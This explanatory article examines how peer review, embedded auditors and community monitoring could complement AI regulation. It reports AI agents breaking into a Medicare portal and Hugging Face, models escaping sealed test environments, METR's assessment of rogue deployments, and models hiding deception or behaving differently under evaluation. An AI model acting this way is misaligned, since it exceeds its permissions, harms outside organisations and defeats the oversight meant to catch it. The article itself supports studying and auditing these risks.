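# Independent expert review and community monitoring as complements to AI regulation

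## Why rules written in advance leave gaps in AI oversight, and three ways to fill them

AI regulation is the law and official practice that governments use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it consists of anticipatory rules, which are legal duties that a legislature sets before anyone has seen the harm in question. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In 2025, California passed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

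Rules written in advance leave gaps because their drafters had to guess what future AI systems would be like and how they would fail. Peer review, external audit and community monitoring could cover some of what the drafters missed. In peer review and external audit, together called independent expert review, qualified people who do not work for a company examine its systems or evidence. In community monitoring, people whom no company appointed, such as users or outside researchers, find and report faults.

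### Why the rules are incomplete

*Law enforcement under incomplete law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) starts from the premise that law has gaps by nature and asks who should enforce it. Courts wait until somebody brings a case, while regulators can act on their own initiative. Where a statute is incomplete, the threat of a lawsuit may deter poorly, and the paper offers a regulator as a possible remedy. Reactive enforcement has already reached AI. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*), four months after the company's agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face.

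The remedy in that theory is a public regulator, though, so incomplete rules alone don't justify using private auditors or volunteers. Whether AI oversight needs them depends on why the rules are incomplete, and there are at least four causes.

Rules written in advance leave gaps partly because legislators cannot list failures they have not thought of. The AI Act came with a list of prohibited practices, but the list had no explicit entry for software that undresses people in photographs. In late 2025, a scandal broke over sexualised images that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had produced of people who never consented. Lawmakers pressed for a ban from then on, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added one, citing technological and social developments since 2024 in its preamble.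 The drafters of the original Act had half expected this, since they had put the list under regular review. The new ban covers tools made for the purpose, and also general tools for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. What counts as adequate depends on the state of the art, so only somebody with current technical knowledge can judge whether a provider's safeguards are enough.

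Systems also change after a check. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board recounts that OpenAI added mental-health functions to a chatbot already in wide use, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. No public authority had approved the chatbot, but if one had done so at launch, the approval would have covered a product with different uses. Changes to the model, the software around it or its users' habits can also make an earlier check out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion that was accurate when reached may mislead in some respects within days or weeks.

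Authorities also lack information that companies have. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on e-mails that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff picked up the message almost 36 hours later. At a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that without this message the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

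For up to eight weeks, OpenAI did not know about the breach either, which limited its advantage. It found the breach by going back through billions of test and training runs, but only OpenAI had the records of those runs. A duty to report incidents could have shortened the delay after 12 August, but it would not have helped in the weeks before, when OpenAI was unaware of the breach. The Australian government is considering such a duty, and OpenAI said it would welcome one.

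The remaining cause is that new AI models arrive faster than rules can be changed. The AI Act amendment was quick by Brussels standards. When negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the European Commission noted that it had made its proposal "only five months ago", in a statement reproduced in IDPC's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and its new bans apply from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. That is about a year from the Grok scandal to an enforceable ban. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, put the interval between new models at three to four months and thought the next interval might be one to two months. On his figure, three or four generations of models came out during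 that year. The amendment also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

Better drafting can partly solve this problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues against rules tailored to one technology because they make the law less adaptable and, if premature, may lock in early designs. A general duty of reasonable care covers failures that nobody listed, but the official or judge who applies it has to decide what was reasonable for a system that few people outside the company understand. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) instead treats every rule as provisional, with institutions free to revise it as they observe results, but this approach requires someone to supply the observations.

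Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this problem an evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They value California's law mainly as a way to generate evidence. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify the claims. General duties, provisional rules and disclosure laws therefore all depend on people outside the company who can investigate it or monitor what its products do. This seems a better argument for outside review than the fact that laws have gaps.

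### Peer review, external audit and community monitoring

In peer review, others in the same profession or industry examine evidence or practice and criticize it, but do not certify it. In AI, the natural document to review is a risk report, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. Researchers at a rival company or a university would read the report and point out where the argument fails.

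In an external audit, an outside body checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and concludes whether they hold up. Brundage and colleagues, who want such audits for frontier developers generally, insist that auditors have access to non-public information, because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) sorts that access into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only give a system inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters, training procedures and source code, and beyond that an auditor may ask for context such as the training data. An auditor needs the parameters to find out whether further training would remove a model's safeguards, but may get quite far without them when looking for biased answers.

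In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) study its internal models. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code and unfinished versions of models and talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the team members and chooses which employees they can talk to. It is debatable whether this is auditing at all, because no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and without one the work is closer to an investigation.

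In community monitoring, users, outside researchers, front-line workers or people affected by a product find and report its faults without being appointed by the company. Most of them see only the public version of the product, but they see it in real use. This is valuable because, according to Diakopoulos, data that real people donate about their experience with a feed algorithm describe its behaviour better than data from simulated users. Some also see consequences that no test inside a company would show, such as a benefit wrongly refused.

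| | Peer review | External audit | Community monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Others in the same profession or industry | An outside body under a contract or a legal mandate | Users, outside researchers, front-line workers, people affected |
| What they may see | The evidence that the developer shares | Non-public models, records and staff, as far as the contract or law allows | The public product and its effects |
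| What they produce | Criticism | A conclusion measured against a standard | Reports of faults, complaints, collected data |
| Who must act on it | The developer, which is free to decline | The company's management; a regulator or customer, if a law or contract gives the conclusion force | Whoever receives the report, usually without any duty to respond |

All three are weak at establishing who must act. Diakopoulos writes that audits produce information, which others must understand and use before anyone is held accountable. The Australian inbox is a small example of this problem, since it was meant to receive warnings from the public, yet a warning about a government breach sat in it for a day and a half. Some bodies have more power, such as Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on user content and issues binding rulings on single cases. Its broader recommendations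 are not binding, so the Board tracks and publishes what Meta does with them, as its founding member explains in Just Security.

### Complement and substitute

The same outside review can complement a rule or substitute for one. It is a complement if the rule stays in force and the review adds information or pressure, and a substitute if it replaces the rule or the liability that would otherwise follow from it.

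METR plans to assess OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. California's law already requires OpenAI to disclose how it manages risk. State officials could compare METR's findings with those disclosures, and every legal duty would stay in place. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* criticises a different arrangement, a scheme from the AI governance nonprofit Fathom in which the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses private verification organisations. A developer that opts in must obtain a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return gets partial protection from certain kinds of liability. If California adopted this scheme and METR, as a licensed organisation, certified OpenAI on the basis of the same tests, the certificate would replace part of what an injured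 person could otherwise claim in court.

A poor audit that complements a rule wastes money and may make an official less vigilant. The harm is much greater when the audit substitutes for liability, because victims end up worse off than they would have been with no audit. This concern underlies the warning in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly built assessment schemes could do more to protect AI companies than people. Fathom's supporters could reply that the standards remain public and that an organisation that fails to uphold them can lose its licence.

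OpenAI's arrangement is not clearly a complement to regulation or a substitute for it. The company presented the assessments as support for its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, so they have little binding federal law to complement. They would become a substitute if companies or legislators began to cite them as a reason to do without such law.

### Where the positions part

Most participants in this debate want some rules and some outside checking, but they disagree about whom to trust with the checking. Brundage and colleagues favour private expert auditors, partly so that safety does not depend entirely on governments' technical capacity. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and asks for evaluators inside the company with an employee's access. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*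 that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Supporters of peer review therefore want those researchers to criticise one another's safety arguments. The founding member of Meta's board who wrote in Just Security trusts neither companies nor states, and wants watchdogs, academic labs and user councils that answer only to the public interest. Fathom would license private reviewers. The opposing view is that public authorities should do the checking, because they can compel access and stop a product. The best argument for this view is Hatheway's, that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, though she has no faith in a federal review that the industry helps to design.

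Five questions of fact divide these camps, and none of them is peculiar to AI.

Paid reviewers may not stay independent. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. An evaluator who hopes for a second contract has a motive to be lenient during the first. Evaluators recognize this risk, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for full editorial control and rules out any payment that depends on the findings. If such terms do not work, the case for private auditors is much weaker, and it is not clear that licensing them would fix the problem.

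A government without AI experts has to delegate some of the checking. In June 2026, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had experience with frontier AI. But telling a good audit from a bad one is the one job a regulator cannot delegate, and it may lose the ability to do that if it delegates nearly everything else.

Supporters of audits and of peer review both assume that experts find serious faults when they look. AI complicates this assumption because a model may behave differently under examination. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but that sign is no longer visible in newer ones.

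It is unclear whether reviewers' findings change what companies do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety policy, which was not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place. According to Just Security, its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors racing ahead. A company that gives up its own promise under competitive pressure can presumably ignore a reviewer's advice too. But a published finding might constrain a company more than a promise it can rewrite alone, because rivals and customers can read the finding.

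AI companies disclosed some of their agents' escapes only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to the Reuters report in Hindustan Times. That is fairly good evidence that skilled outsiders add to what officials and hired experts would find anyway. We can infer little from it about ordinary users or affected communities, who lack the researchers' tools.

It is also unclear whether any reviewer can keep pace with AI, a problem that older industries faced in a milder form. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Mother Jones reported that they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly below those of human researchers. An independent reviewer with full access and a legal mandate would have faced the same volume of records.

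## The case for expert auditors working inside AI companies

Supporters of expert auditing want outsiders to work inside AI companies for months or years, rather than the six days investigators had at OpenAI, with access to models, records and staff closed to the public. They include AVERI, an institute for AI auditing led by Miles Brundage; METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control; and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. Brundage and colleagues made the fullest case in a January 2026 paper with more than 40 authors, including some from METR and Apollo, though not every author endorses every claim.

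The argument starts with the fact that the evidence is confidential. Companies could publish more than they do, but some of the relevant facts would be dangerous to publish. A developer that described exactly how it stops a model from helping with biological weapons would also be telling people how to get around the safeguard. Some of the riskiest systems may never reach the public, because the developer uses them only internally or gives a few customers versions with fewer restrictions. Outsiders learn little about these systems by testing the public product.

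Somebody therefore has to see the confidential evidence, and Brundage and colleagues don't think the company's own staff are enough. A developer wants to release models quickly and also has to decide whether they are too dangerous to release, so its safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Close-knit teams can also talk themselves out of their doubts. As evidence that outsiders help, the paper cites British and American government testers, who found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is stronger evidence for outside testing in general than for private auditors, since the testers worked for governments.

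The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts part of the argument. It regards outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal processes, particularly for models near a dangerous level of capability and in highly specialised or classified fields. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing auditors who would choose their own tests and measures and could widen an inquiry if they found something unexpected.

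Governments could do this work, and some already do. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI. But Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep the specialists this work requires, or to adapt as models change. They also don't want a single institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. That might matter because a government can change an institution's priorities, as the US government did in 2025 when it refocused the British institute's American counterpart on national security. Under their proposal, private auditors would examine the companies, while public authorities would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in financial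 auditing.

### What the auditors would examine

The audits would cover four kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack. The second is unintended AI behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files. The third is poor information security, including inadequate protection of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The fourth is harm that emerges from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Here the audits would go beyond California's Senate Bill 53, which does not cover this kind of harm.

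Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. That is reassuring about past failures, but it is little evidence about the ones nobody has seen yet, which were also a problem for the legislators. Brundage and colleagues left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI, to concentrate on harm directly traceable to a company's decisions.

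An audit of one model can be accurate and still give a false picture of the company. The paper calls this an abstraction error. An auditor may find that a public chatbot is well protected while the developer runs another model internally with broader permissions. The chatbot itself may also change the next day, when an engineer connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the same harm when other software chains many of its actions together. Good security around the public product is of little use if a thief can copy the weights from the computers used for training, because a stolen model runs without the company's safeguards.

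The auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of how the company used its chips may reveal a training run that it didn't disclose. Auditors can better judge how far to trust the company's safety documents if they ask in interviews who decides on releases and what incentives the people who write those documents have.

### The AI Assurance Levels

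No auditor can yet check all of this thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it deserves.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What could still escape the auditor | Feasibility, as the authors saw it in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
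| AAL-2 | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; safety arguments, past incidents, samples of training logs; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; training data; any decision or process, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
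| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware; sites and staff at short notice, with several independent teams | Evasion techniques unknown even to well-funded experts | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on the company's formal statements. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model being examined is the one customers use, and compares written policy with what staff say happens. These checks can expose sloppiness or a company that reported only its favourable results, but probably not a company that set out to lie, because the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative.

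An AAL-3 auditor can look anywhere and can track how the company used its computing power, a method called compute accounting. A large secret training run should show up as a gap in the accounts. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company will cheat whenever it can. The methods resemble those used in arms control and include unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think this level might eventually be necessary to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

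The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. As of January 2026, it considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The audits it recommends for the near term could therefore catch carelessness but not determined deception. This weakens a case that begins with distrust of companies that check themselves, although carelessness may well be the more common problem. Part of the paper's answer is that auditors should do as financial auditors do and draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

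Cost is a weak objection to these audits. The paper loosely estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year, of which an audit at the highest level would be a few per cent. Finding qualified auditors is harder than paying for them. Many experts own shares in the companies, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors, so the paper proposes barring experts from leading an audit of a company whose shares they own but letting them help if they disclose the holding. It also proposes training academics to do audits.

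Audit findings would expire, and each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and leave fast-changing settings to automated monitoring. There is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change. Too high a threshold will leave certificates in force after they no longer describe the system, while certificates will lapse every few days if the threshold is too low.

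The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals such as the one at the energy company Enron. The AI version would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. A government would give final approval to the standards, but the nonprofit could pay its staff more than government salaries. Several governments might appoint its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for one country or industry to capture the body. The proposal reduces the number of experts the state must hire, but the new body would have to compete with the auditors and the AI companies for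 good ones.

### Why testing the final model came to seem insufficient

Outside testers have typically received access to a nearly finished AI model shortly before its release. This timing made sense if the main danger was what customers might do with the model. Even so, UK AISI planned early on to test models during training as well, and again after a major update or when a new technique made them more capable.

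Since then, some of the danger has moved to before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's Claude models also got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and broke into real organisations' systems. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent either incident. It would also miss a model that a company uses every day to write its software but never releases.

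Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, could appear harmless in tests and act differently afterwards. Better test questions may not solve this, so Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to examine the model's internals.

Apollo Research also wants outside auditors to conduct what it calls a training-run assessment, which examines intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. Suppose a model begins to deceive its users halfway through training, and the developer trains it until the deception disappears from the tests. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to hide the deception better. Tests of the final version might give the same results in either case. The training records would at least show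 the warning sign and how the developer responded.

Pre-release tests can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, which is a reason to add safeguards, but they are much weaker evidence that it will behave well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results apply much beyond the settings of the test.

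### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best example so far of an assessment not tied to a release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each company also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and findings from an exercise in which evaluators worked inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses.

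METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (which harmful actions they were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected that to change, and thought rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months.

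Nobody could have reached this conclusion from public information alone, which is fairly good evidence for the auditors' main claim about access. But METR qualified the conclusion with "plausibly" and did not report finding a rogue deployment. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents at one of the four companies could do serious harm without permission, but it doesn't establish how long a rogue deployment could survive.

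METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. The study was still a modest audit by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. It looked at whole companies, as they recommend, but the assessment window was a month and much of the evidence came from the companies. By the January paper's levels, it seems closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2.

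The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to the conclusions. They could also leave at any point without METR disclosing it. All four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth began the exercise and left. METR disclosed these terms and said future assessments should have clearer standards. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and its website lists one for August to October.

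### From visiting auditors to embedded evaluators

In September 2026, AI companies began to promise the permanent outside evaluators that auditors had proposed in papers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, in an essay that called for slower development of advanced models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) recounts, and on 12 September he pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month committed six companies to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. These commitments did not settle who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or to whom they would report.

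The AI Evaluator Forum tried to settle some of those questions with an open letter on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Besides the editorial control and the ban on payment for favourable findings that they asked for, the signatories said that:

- an evaluator should not belong to an AI company or do other significant business with it;
- each company should admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff;
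- evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, with redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or privacy;
- the company should not retaliate over an unflattering conclusion, and evaluators should have funding that would survive one;
- their access should match that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

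The rule about other business soon looked difficult to meet. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR, for example, takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free model access and usage.

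On 14 October METR published its own proposal for the evidence developers should produce about loss of control. One part covers alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match its developer's. METR would analyse incidents inside the company and consider whether training might be suppressing signs of something worse. When something goes wrong, evaluators would read the transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Another part covers whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and the third measures how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research.

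METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A dispute at OpenAI that month shows why privacy might matter. The company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But access to employees is of little use to evaluators if those employees fear losing their jobs for talking.

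The day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. This arrangement was much closer to the Forum's conditions than the pilot had been, but it fell short of AAL-3 because it excluded model architecture.

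Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, part of the November agreements, takes a narrower question and breaks it into claims. The question is whether a model could secretly work against its developers, which Apollo calls subversion. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
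3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, its reasoning would be detectable.

A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one about the training incentives and one about the rest. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if nobody could have detected subversion. Separating the claims lets readers see which one failed or went unchecked, which a single verdict on safety might hide.

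### Secure access

Giving evaluators more access increases what they could leak. In workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies, Hurel and colleagues identified seven security risks. An intruder or dishonest evaluator might steal a model, learn enough about it to reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or find a way past its safeguards. The other three risks are more mundane: someone might expose information by accident, steal an evaluator's password or leave an account open after the work has ended.

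attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The contractor was not an evaluator, but evaluators' accounts could be exploited in the same way.

Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, respond by separating six types of access, from asking a model questions to using the computers it runs on. They rate the severity of each risk for each type of access and match safeguards to the risks. An evaluator gets only the access a test requires, for a limited time, and they specify whether the developer, the evaluator or both must maintain each safeguard. A company worried about protecting its model weights could still let an auditor see its incident records.

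Evaluators also need to keep secrets, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model to answer them well, and the test is then no longer a valid measure. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that an arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner can't read. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, evaluation in such enclaves had been tested only on small systems not in commercial use.

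By August 2026, AVERI had used the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains the procedure. Both parties approved the code that would run in Google's enclave, and the hardware confirmed that this code was running. AVERI's questions and Google's weights entered the enclave encrypted, and neither party saw the other's input. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

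An enclave works well when auditors only need to query a model, but they can't use it to interview an engineer or learn why a manager overruled a safety team. For that kind of evidence, Brundage and colleagues borrow an idea from company mergers, where a small "clean team" may read a rival's confidential papers but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under contracts that penalize leaks. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

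Trade secrets are a harder problem than theft because the information a company most wants to protect may also be evidence that a model is dangerous. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. In response, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval. The highest tier is the employee-like access that METR has. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from an event in May 2026, notes that the field still had no shared working definition of access, so two companies could both promise "employee-level" access and show an evaluator very different things.

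## The case for peer review of AI safety claims

A peer reviewer can start with a document and enough knowledge to criticise it, whereas an auditor inside an AI company needs a standard for judging the findings and access on terms that nobody has fully settled. Scientific journals use peer review, and nuclear operators have long reviewed one another's practices without legal force.

Peer review also tests reasoning, which matters because a company can follow every step of its own safety policy and still draw a bad conclusion. If the criticism is public, other companies can learn to avoid the same mistake.

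### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began publishing outside reviews of its risk reports in October 2025. In the pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's models might take harmful actions that nobody intended. They judged the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low and recommended improvements.

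The review of Anthropic's February 2026 report was much more critical. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI able to do researchers' work could speed up dangerous science, including the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understood that field best. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

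METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes what the reviewers saw. Anthropic gave them the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. METR also had unpublished material from an earlier review of Opus 4.6.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

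Five employees initially chose a different answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet it. METR also thought that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

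Even with a better survey, the argument would have had a problem, because AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation. For example, AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic had therefore ruled out only one of the ways the danger could arise.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field. If METR had had only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A compliance check might well have passed the same report, since Anthropic had surveyed its staff and published the result.

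METR expected Anthropic to make two small corrections to the report. One was to make clear that one employee had never answered the question directly, and the other was to restore the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements. METR sent the company a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the final review, one of the report as it stood and one of the report with the expected corrections. The corrections would make the report more accurate, but they would not fix the survey or the gap in the argument.

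METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, acknowledging that it lacked expertise in those fields. The omission turned out to be significant because in August, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous use, and retroactively revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk. A specialist reviewer might also have missed the gap, but a review of one chapter is no evidence that the others are sound.

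### What more access added

METR reviewed two parts of the August report under very different conditions. For the part on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

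For the part on automated research, METR had private data and interviews with employees, gathered over about 11 weeks for a separate measurement of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

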